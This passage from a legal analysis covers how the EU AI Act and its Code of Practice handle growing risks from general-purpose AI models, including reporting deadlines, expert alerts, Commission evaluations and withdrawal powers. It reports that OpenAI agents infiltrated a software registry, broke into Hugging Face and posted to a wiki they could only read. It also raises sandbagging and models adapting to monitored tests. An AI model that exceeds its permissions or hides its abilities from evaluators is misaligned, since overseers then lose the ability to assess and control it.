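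This commits the company to removing the model without waiting for an order if no lesser measure is enough. The Commission's separate power to require removal comes from the Act. The words "as necessary" leave a lot to the company's judgement, because it may conclude that a new filter is enough. The Code sets a deadline in days for submitting an approved report, but not for restricting a model. The closest it comes is the rule that the risks must be acceptable "prior to proceeding". Read strictly, this would require a company to suspend at least the dangerous uses while it works on a remedy. The strict reading fits the text better, particularly as the measure also covers risks that are only about to become unacceptable, though a company might argue that it can keep the service running during a short reassessment.

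### An example: a new tool four months after release

Suppose a company releases a hosted model on Monday 1 June 2026. Under the company's framework, a model reaches the next cyber tier when it breaks into a test network unaided in at least half of its attempts. The model succeeded in 15% of attempts before release, and the company treated anything below 35% as safely under the tier. The company stated in its Model Report that the justification would no longer hold if the model scored higher.

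On Thursday 1 October an outside developer publishes a free tool that helps the model keep track of a long attack, and the success rate rises to 60%. The company learns of this the following Monday from a security forum it monitors. In the table, the company acts promptly, and the count of business days is not adjusted for public holidays.

| Date | What the company does | Time limit in the Code |
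|---|---|---|
| By 18 May 2026 | Approves its safety framework | Two weeks before release |
| By 1 June | Gives the AI Office the Model Report | By the time of release |
| 5 to 8 October | Repeats its automated hacking test with the new tool and confirms the 60% | At the trigger points it has chosen |
| 8 October | Limits cybersecurity work to vetted customers and starts a full assessment | Before it continues to supply the model at unacceptable risk |
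| 12 October to 6 November | Runs the full tests, with outside evaluators | Enough time, with at least 20 business days as the example |
| 13 November | Approves the updated Model Report | A reasonable time after 5 October |
| By 20 November | Sends the update to the AI Office | Five business days after approval |
| By 8 April 2027 | Finds a new reference for models it had cleared by comparison with this one, or assesses them fully | Six months after the model stops being a safe reference |

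Without the new tool, the next regular report would have been due by 1 December, if the model was among the company's most capable and no exception applied. The November update presumably restarts the six-month reporting period. The yearly review of the framework, otherwise due by 1 June 2027, should also come earlier, because the model's capabilities have changed materially and the company's margin was too small.

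The company has to restrict the model before it finishes the tests, and more than a month before the AI Office receives the full explanation. By 8 October it has strong evidence that the model has passed the tier, so it can foresee that the risk will be unacceptable unless the safeguards required for that tier are already in place. The exact dates matter less than this order. A slower company could spend longer on its tests and approvals and argue that the time was still reasonable. If someone had used the tool in a real attack, the much shorter deadlines for serious incidents might also have applied.

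If the company had instead built the tool itself and planned to launch it on 1 October, it would have had to complete the tests and the updated report before the launch. Allowing 20 business days for testing alone, it would have had to begin by 3 September, and it would have discovered the problem before releasing the tool.

If the model were open-weight, the company could remove the download and change the licence for later copies, but it could not limit the tool to vetted users. The Code requires signatories to choose safeguards that take account of how they release a model. The company should therefore consider the possibility of such a tool before it publishes the weights.

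### Who has signed, and what others must show

The Code began with more signatories than it has now. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In July 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set out how its safety work follows the Code.

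Some signatories have no model to which the Safety and Security chapter applies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that the compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them no longer among the most advanced.

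Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Meta declined to sign. All four have published open-weight models, so the Code's commitments to monitor, restrict and withdraw models do not cover some of the developers whose models are hardest to recall.

These companies must still comply with Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that they place on the EU market. A company that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Act doesn't define these means. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the Code. They also warn that companies outside the Code may receive more requests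 for information.

A non-signer thus does not have to meet the five-day deadline for an updated report or provide six-monthly updates, but it must persuade the Commission that its own arrangements serve the same purpose. The Commission might accept, for example, continuous automated testing with a quarterly summary. A company that stopped testing at release would find it very hard to reconcile that with the wording of the Act.

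### The objection that providers grade themselves

Under the Code, the company that makes a model also sets the tiers, chooses most of the tests, decides on the margin and judges whether the result is acceptable. It stands to lose customers if it judges the result unacceptable. On this view, the EU has given private companies a decision about public safety that a legislature or regulator should make.

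xAI's framework gives the objection some force. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared companies' risk governance with the Code in November 2025, it found that xAI had not explicitly defined how it reaches decisions about deployment. The framework linked deployment to benchmark thresholds and allowed the company to revoke accounts or temporarily shut systems down. But it also argued that the expected benefits of deployment "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", so a bad result might not stop a release. The Code's rules on acceptance do not mention benefits, and they do not clearly forbid a company to count them either.

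Supporters can point out that the company usually knows far more about its model than anyone else, and a regulator would struggle to write a fixed threshold that stayed sensible for long. The Code also requires the company to give the AI Office the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each and more on request. The Office can see how the company reached its decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. One way for a company to meet the Code's rules on responsibility is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development.

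Companies assess their own models, but if the Commission doubts what it has been told, it can check and override a company's assessment. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the Commission's first choice, with formal powers available if these are not enough.

These checks should work better against a careless company than a shrewd one. A company that defines a tier vaguely, or sets it so high that no likely model will reach it, could meet every deadline in the Code without ever having to restrict a model. The AI Office would have to notice this in the framework and challenge it. It can compare the framework with those of other companies, which should make an unusually lenient threshold easier to spot.

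The company's earlier statements also constrain it after release, because it has told the AI Office in writing what would make its justification fail. If that happens, it cannot easily claim that the event was unimportant. This helps only if the conditions were specific, such as "a score above 35% on our network test". A condition like "a significant increase in cyber capability" leaves plenty of room for argument.

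It also helps only if the AI Office has staff who can tell the difference. In their 2025 statement, the drafting chairs called for its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They wrote that its employees were exceptional but few, and so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI.

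## How news of a greater risk reaches the Commission

The AI Office learns a good deal from the Model Reports that signatories of the Code send it, but these depend on the company's own judgement and may arrive weeks after a discovery. Under the AI Act, providers must also report serious incidents, a panel of scientists can raise an alert, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. The Commission has also set up reporting tools for whistleblowers and the public.

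### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, it must also inform national authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that causes one of these harms, directly or indirectly:

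- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" makes the definition fairly broad. If a chatbot tells a nurse the wrong dose and the patient dies, the incident counts even though the nurse gave the drug. The word "irreversible" narrows the definition, because a power cut that engineers repair within an hour would probably not qualify as disruption of infrastructure, even if it affected many homes.

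The definition refers to AI systems, whereas Article 55 concerns models, and official guidance does little to connect the two. The European Commission (2025) explained the definition in draft guidance that September, but the draft concerns Article 73, the separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves unanswered.

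### What a company reports, and how quickly

Measure 9.3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm the model contributed to.

| Harm | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and unauthorised copying of a model's weights | Within 5 days |
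| Death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Within 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the incident. A reasonable suspicion of involvement is enough to start it. Only exceptional circumstances excuse a late report. The Code sets these deadlines in "days", not the "business days" it uses elsewhere, so weekends presumably count. The deadline for reporting a cyberattack is shorter than the one for a death, perhaps because the attack may still be going on.

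The initial report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It also covers what the company has done or plans to do, and what the company recommends the authorities do. The analysis of root causes, including any safeguards that failed, can come later. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution.

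Suppose a company learns on Monday 5 October 2026 that criminals used its model to break into a hospital's network. It must send the first report by Saturday 10 October. If it sends the report that day, an update is due by 7 November. If it resolves the incident on 20 November, the final report is due within 60 days, by 19 January 2027. An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks, so the company has considerable influence over when the 60 days begin.

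Signatories must also look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, research papers and social media. If they have a direct reporting channel, they must tell users and companies that build on the model how to use it. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Companies that have not signed the Code do not have to meet its deadlines, but they must still report without undue delay.

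An incident report can prompt the Commission to use its powers, but does not oblige it to. To encourage companies to report incidents, the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### The RubyGems incident

RubyGems is an online registry of software for the Ruby programming language. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that some of its AI agents, which carry out tasks independently, had infiltrated the registry in May. Ruby Central, which runs the site, reported that it accepted no new registrations for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026).

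Independent security researchers revealed OpenAI's part in the incident on 11 September. A week later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report. By then, the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It could not confirm the researchers' allegation that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

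These facts are hard to fit into Article 3(49). The published accounts describe no deaths or injuries. Even if a software registry counts as critical infrastructure, a four-day halt to registrations is reversible. The time and money needed to remove 500 files probably do not amount to serious harm to property. The agents might have infringed fundamental rights if, for example, they had obtained personal data. Without evidence of such an infringement, OpenAI can reasonably argue that the Act did not require a report.

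The Code, which OpenAI has signed, supports the opposite conclusion. If the agents attacked the registry, the incident looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which OpenAI would have to report within five days of learning that its models were involved. However, the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, and Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI could therefore argue that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the listed harms. That reading is possible but not the most natural, since the Code lists breaches separately from those harms.

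OpenAI reported its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required that report but may not require reports of future incidents. Euractiv describes the break-in as apparently the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents and suggests that the company may be reading its reporting duty narrowly.

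Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported another incident in May, when thousands of its agents posted about 18,000 messages on a German wiki that they had permission only to read. According to *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026), Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) understood this to be a report about the wiki and doubted that the event met the Act's definition of a serious incident. Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier's reported words do not make clear which incident the report concerned.

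Hennis adds that the Commission would not disclose when the report arrived, and that OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks before the public did. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company met its deadline without knowing when it found out and when its report arrived.

### Dangers that have not caused a reportable harm

A dangerous capability is not a serious incident. In the earlier example, a free tool raised a model's success rate in attacks on a test network from 15% to 60%. If nobody has used the tool in a real attack, the company has no incident to report. A signatory to the Code would have to update its Model Report, but only within a reasonable time. A company that has not signed must still reassess the risk, but has no express duty to tell the AI Office promptly what it found. This is a serious weakness, because the best time to restrict a model is before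 anyone gets hurt.

A similar problem arises with near misses, such as when an agent starts to interfere with a power station's controls and an engineer stops it in time. Hennis points out that the Act never mentions near misses. Under the Code, a near miss can prompt a new assessment, and a company may have to include data on near misses when it reports a related incident. But it does not have to report a near miss separately.

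Incidents during testing can count as serious incidents. Recital 115 refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, and the Code's reporting commitment covers the model's whole lifecycle. But the Act may not apply to a model that a company has never placed on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

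It is also unclear whether providers must report harm that occurs outside the EU. Article 3(49) does not specify where a death or damage to property must happen, so a death in Brazil linked to a model sold in Europe fits its wording. Article 73, by contrast, requires providers of high-risk systems to report to the country where the incident occurred. A model provider might argue that Article 55 concerns risks at EU level, but that seems a weak reason not to report an incident if Europeans can use the same model in the same way.

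### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel can raise an alert before harm occurs. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. They serve renewable two-year terms and must be independent of AI providers.

Under *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. An alert on the second ground could lead the Commission to designate a model trained below the compute threshold, whose provider need not notify the Commission. An alert must name the provider's point of contact, describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and include anything else the panel considers relevant, such as information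 it has gathered itself.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. A simple majority of the panel's members must approve an alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information from the provider, evaluate the model or ask for measures to reduce the risk. If it does none of these, it closes the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start once the alert is complete.

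European Commission's *Recital 163* describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" use its powers.

The panel may struggle to find enough evidence for an alert to the AI Office. It can hold hearings, but it may need the AI Office's help to get documents from a provider. A member who is already leading a task for the panel can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request them. The member needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members, and must show that they could not complete the task without the documents. The AI Office can still refuse. Members receive fees only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative would apparently work unpaid.

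The panel does not appear to have made any alert public by early December 2026. It could have issued one confidentially, because it need not publish opinions that would reveal trade secrets. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). By late November it had a chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and a vice-chair, Nicolas Moës (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

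### Complaints from companies that build on a model

A company that builds a product on someone else's model may notice a problem before the model's provider does. For instance, a firm that sells a coding assistant might find that an update to the underlying model has made the assistant attack other computers. Article 89 gives such "downstream providers" the right to complain to the Commission.

A complaint must identify the model's provider, describe the facts, cite the provisions at issue and explain why the complainant believes the provider broke them. The European Commission provides a form in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July, and asks for supporting evidence where possible. The Commission examines the complaint confidentially but does not promise a decision by any particular date.

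The coding firm must allege a breach of the rules. Showing that the model had become dangerous would not be enough, though the firm could argue that the provider had failed to assess or reduce the risk. The firm must also identify itself to the Commission. Even if the Commission handles the complaint confidentially, the firm may hesitate to accuse a supplier on which its whole product depends.

### Whistleblowers and the public

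Employees often know about a problem before anyone outside the company does. The Commission launched its whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025, before its enforcement powers began. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. They can report suspected breaches by a model's provider anonymously. The AI Office can then ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox while the person remains anonymous (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

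That makes it possible to investigate a tip such as "management has seen the new test results and decided not to report them". The EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected such whistleblowers against retaliation since 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it may offer little protection to an engineer employed in California.

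Members of the public can complain about AI systems through a separate channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*. It expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which cover the duties of model providers. Someone could use it to complain that a chatbot breaks the Act's rules for products, but not that its maker failed to reassess the underlying model.

An independent researcher who finds a dangerous capability may therefore have no formal channel to report it as a breach of the model rules, unless they have a professional connection to the provider or build a product on the model. Without such a channel, they can only contact the company, the AI Office or a member of the scientific panel informally, or publish their findings, as the RubyGems researchers did.

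## How the Commission can inspect a model

An incident report or a complaint may worry the Commission, but it is rarely enough to establish how dangerous a model is. To find out, the Commission can talk to the provider, demand documents or test the model.

In the earlier example, a hosted model using a free outside tool succeeded in 60% of its attacks on a test network. Suppose now that its provider has not signed the Code and has told the AI Office nothing, and that an official reads about the tool on a security forum.

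### From a phone call to a compulsory test

| Step | When it is available | What the Commission asks for | What the company can do | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | At any time | Explanations and documents | Decline, or answer only in part | None in itself |
| Structured dialogue | Before a formal request | Details of internal tests, safeguards and procedures | Put its case before the request arrives | None in itself |
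| Request for information (Article 91) | When the Commission is assessing compliance | Required documentation and any other necessary information | Reply through lawyers and ask for more time | A fine |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | Access to the model | Ask for more time and raise concerns about the experts | A fine |

The AI Office has held technical compliance dialogues since August 2025 and expects to intensify them, according to the European Commission, although the AI Act does not mention them. In the example, an official might call the company and ask whether it has repeated its hacking test with the new tool. This is quick, and a company may be more open with an official trying to clarify a problem than with one preparing a fine. But the company may also answer selectively, and the fine for misleading information covers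 replies to formal requests, not informal remarks.

The Act allows the AI Office to hold a structured dialogue before it requests information or access, but doesn't require one or prescribe its format. BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the dialogue to be compulsory before any request for access, because a company's existing documents might already contain the answers the AI Office needs. The final rules leave it optional. An invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can impose a fine.

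The first measure a provider must comply with is a request for information. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission can demand the documentation a provider must already keep and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. It does not need evidence of a breach. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. Lawyers may reply for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for any errors.

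In the example, the Commission could ask for the company's test results, the scaffold and token budget used in the tests, and the date on which the company learned of the tool. The company might truthfully reply that it has never tested the model with the tool. That would reflect badly on a provider with a duty to keep assessing its model, but the Commission still would not know how dangerous the model is. The company could also argue that a duty to supply information does not oblige it to run new tests.

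The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for refusing a request for information or access (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the limit for such refusals as 1% or €7.5 million, but Article 101 sets no lower maximum for them.

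The AI Office does not always have to take the four steps in order. In 2026, however, it did move from voluntary to formal questions with OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

### Two grounds for an evaluation

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on either of two grounds. The Office must first consult the AI Board but does not need its agreement.

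One ground on which the Commission can inspect any general-purpose model is that the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. In practice, the Commission therefore has to ask for information first. If the company replied that it had no results with the new tool, the Commission would have a good reason to inspect the model.

The other ground is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel. Christoph describes this ground as depending on an alert, which is narrower than the article's wording. The ground applies only to models with systemic risk, but the Commission need not first request information or suspect a breach. It can therefore use this ground when a provider tested its model honestly but still underestimated it, without accusing the provider of anything.

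CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, argued that access to a model should be a last resort. That argument fits the first ground, where documents come before testing, better than the second. If the Commission has not yet classed a model as having systemic risk, the provider could dispute an evaluation on the second ground, so the Commission would be safer designating the model first.

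A request for access must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The model can stay on the market during the evaluation unless the Commission orders interim measures.

### What access the Commission can demand

Article 92 mentions access through an API (the interface other software uses to send requests to a model) and through other technical means, "including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers began.

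Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission may demand the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and for more. The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation.

The provider must also make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation. It could not, for example, grant access and then suspend the evaluators' account for sending too many requests about malware. The Commission can also set minimum speeds. These rules address a real problem, since the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026).

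BSA objected to the draft's inclusion of weights, which are trade secrets and a target for theft. It argued that the AI Office could achieve its aims through a controlled API or a secure testing environment. The Commission kept the power to request weights, but the requirement that access be appropriate gives a company grounds to propose that evaluators examine them on the company's own servers without taking a copy.

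Another contentious rule lets the Commission require the provider to switch off any logs (automatic records of who has used a system and how) that would track the evaluators. CCIA Europe argued that this conflicts with the provider's duty to protect its model against cyberattack, and BSA argued that the provider could no longer check what the evaluators had done with their access. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supported the rule because a company that can watch the tests can adapt its model to them, for instance by training it to refuse exactly the questions the evaluators ask.

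The draft allowed the Commission to have "any" such logs disabled and removed. The final text lets it have them disabled only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. That should allow a compromise in which the company records which accounts connected and how much data left its servers, but not what the evaluators asked the model.

Uuk also wanted the regulation to guarantee access to versions of a model without its safeguards. The final text does not expressly do so, but the Commission can ask for such a version if the provider's employees use one. If none exists, evaluators with access to the weights could fine-tune the model to remove many of its refusals.

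Access to the computers that host a model is harder to enforce, because many providers rent them from a cloud company. BSA pointed out that a provider may have no legal right to let anyone into another company's data centre, and the final regulation does not resolve this. The problem is less serious for an open-weight model, since the Commission can download it and run it on its own machines. The Commission would still need the provider's records of training and earlier tests.

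### Who carries out the tests

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Article 4 of the regulation allows it to choose them through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or through public procurement. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

CCIA Europe objected to using panel members as evaluators, partly because the panel's job is to raise alerts. The objection is legally weak because the Act expressly permits their appointment. The practical concern is stronger, since a scientist who voted for an alert may want the evaluation to confirm it, and no rule automatically excludes that scientist.

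When the Commission judges an expert's independence, Article 3 requires it to consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any earlier evaluations for the Commission. It must also consider contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission weighs these factors, so a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Experts must declare their interests, a requirement missing from the draft, and must protect the confidential information they receive.

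By comparison, the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, according to Uuk. The EU's food safety agency requires declarations covering five years. Because few people can test advanced models and many of them work for AI companies, Uuk proposed admitting people with recent industry ties until August 2028 and tightening the rules afterwards. Uuk also recommended barring evaluators from joining an AI provider for 12 months after their appointment, but the Commission did not adopt this.

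A provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert. The Commission may end the appointment in response only if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria, so suspicion of bias alone would not be enough. The Commission may also dismiss an expert who fails to keep information secure, or whose circumstances change in a way that casts serious doubt on their independence.

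### Finding what the developer's tests missed

Outside evaluators have usually had far less access than the EU rules now allow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that their access depended on the developer's discretion and was often limited to an API. METR tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and reported that its own set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have deliberately underperformed without METR noticing.

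*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. With "black-box" access, testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought. "Grey-box" access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, and may allow testers to fine-tune the model. With "white-box" access, testers can examine and alter everything inside the model.

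Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer to a request once in 10,000 attempts. If the public made that request a million times, the answer would appear about 100 times. A black-box tester who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A grey-box tester who knows which answer to look for can calculate its probability from the token probabilities.

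Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model's refusals hide. Charnock and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal state and uncovered dangerous capabilities that ordinary questions had missed. Much of this work used open-weight models, so it is less certain how well the methods work on the largest hosted models.

Evaluators do not always need deep access to a model. In the example, anyone with an account and the free tool could discover the 60% success rate. The earlier experiments on scaffolds and token budgets also showed large differences without access to the model's internals. An evaluator may therefore learn more from a skilled engineer and a large budget than from a copy of the weights, particularly if the Commission first uses Article 91 to obtain the company's own best scaffold.

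Testing a model can be expensive. Suppose the evaluators set 200 tasks and allow ten attempts at each, with 50 million tokens per attempt. If the model uses them all, the test takes 100 billion tokens, which would cost $500,000 at an illustrative price of $5 per million. Allowing only 2.5 million tokens per attempt reduces the cost to $25,000, but the test may then badly understate the model's ability. The regulation contains no rule on who pays. To finish the larger test in four weeks, the model would have to process more than 40,000 tokens a second continuously. A provider's ordinary usage limits could make that impossible, so the power to set minimum speeds is useful.

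Evaluators also need time to build tests, correct mistakes and repeat surprising results. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, far short of the Code's 20 business days. The regulation sets no minimum, so the Commission can choose a suitable period for each model. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed stationing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. This would give evaluators much longer with each model.

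The Commission can get access to a model more easily than it can find people qualified to evaluate it. A thorough evaluation may need specialists in hacking or biology, engineers who can build good scaffolds, and researchers who can interpret a model's internal states. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 employees in July 2026, and Christoph describes the pool of qualified outsiders as even smaller. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

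A skilled evaluator and the company may reach different results even if neither has missed anything. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it measured GPT-6 Astra's abilities, treating the model as capable but unwilling. An evaluator who counted them as failures would calculate a lower score from the same answers. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where companies make such choices and require them to explain each one. The Commission can already ask about these choices under Article 91, but only if its officials realise that the company had a choice.

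## The Commission's power to require mitigation, withdrawal or recall

An evaluation can show that a model is dangerous, but it does not oblige the provider to act. The Commission can require action under Article 93 of the AI Act. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service. Article 93 was the only binding provision that applied to the underlying general-purpose model.

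### What the Commission can request

*Article 93*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate".

| Point | What the Commission can request | Further condition in the text |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None, though the wording implies that the provider is not complying |
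| (b) | Mitigation measures, such as better filters | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
| (c) | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | None |

Article 53 covers documentation, copyright and the summary of training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint an EU representative. Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If a provider stops testing such a model after release, the Commission apparently cannot use point (a) to request that it resume testing. It would have to rely on point (b) or (c), or fine the provider for breaching Article 55.

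Neither point (b) nor point (c) requires the provider to have broken a rule. In the earlier example, if the AI Office's evaluation confirmed the 60% success rate on the network test, the Commission could request better filters even if the company had tested its model carefully.

### How much evidence withdrawal requires

Under point (b), the Commission must carry out its own evaluation before it can request mitigation. A worrying incident report or research paper is not enough, and a thorough evaluation may take weeks. Point (c), which covers removing a model from the European market, does not require an evaluation. Read literally, the Act therefore makes it easier for the Commission to have a model removed than to request a mitigation such as a better filter.

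Three arguments support the literal reading. The legislature wrote a condition into point (b) and left it out of point (c), and a court would hesitate to add it. The Commission may also need to act before it can finish an evaluation, for example if criminals are already using a model to attack hospitals. And if withdrawal depended on an evaluation, a provider willing to risk a fine could keep its model on sale by obstructing the evaluators.

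On a stricter reading, withdrawal is available only after milder measures have failed or an evaluation has shown that they would fail. Christoph describes it as a measure for "the most extreme case", and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) writes that the AI Office can request it "in serious cases". These phrases are probably good predictions of how the Commission will behave, but neither comes from Article 93, and they don't show that the Act requires this sequence.

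The most convincing reading lies between these two and relies on proportionality, a general principle of EU law. Proportionality requires that a measure can achieve its aim, that no less burdensome measure would work equally well, and that the burden is not excessive compared with the benefit. The words "necessary and appropriate" also support this reading. On this reading, the Commission could request withdrawal without a formal evaluation, but it would need strong evidence and a good explanation of why a milder measure would fail.

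In the example, limiting cybersecurity work to vetted customers would probably deal with most of the danger. A request to withdraw the whole model, including from schools and accountants, would be hard to defend, though less so if attackers kept getting past the vetting or the company could not reliably tell cybersecurity work from other programming.

EU law on ordinary products gives some idea of what a court might expect. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets out how national authorities police the safety of products on sale. Under Article 19, authorities must have a product that presents a serious risk withdrawn or recalled if no other effective means can eliminate the risk, or else prohibit its sale. They must base their decision on the nature of the hazard and its likelihood, and the existence of safer products is not enough. The AI Act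 does not apply Article 19 to general-purpose models, so this is only an analogy, but it describes a proportionate recall fairly well.

The difference between points (b) and (c) could also lead to disputes over which one applies. A new filter is clearly mitigation, and closing the model to European customers is clearly restriction. But suppose the Commission wants the company to stop offering the model with access to a command line, which lets the model run programs. The company could call this mitigation and insist on an evaluation, while the Commission could call it a restriction on how the company supplies the model. Article 93 does not settle which point covers such a measure.

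Point (c) also covers models without systemic risk. In theory, the Commission could request the withdrawal of a small model because its provider had never published a summary of the training data. Proportionality would normally rule this out, since the Commission could first request the summary under point (a).

According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), the Commission's enforcement powers reach models released before August 2025 only in August 2027, when their providers must comply with the Act's duties. That date makes sense for fines for breaching those duties. But point (c) does not depend on a breach, so the Commission could argue that it can already request an older model's withdrawal. The provider would reply that the legislature meant to give it until 2027, and the wording does not clearly exclude either position.

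### Whether a request is an order

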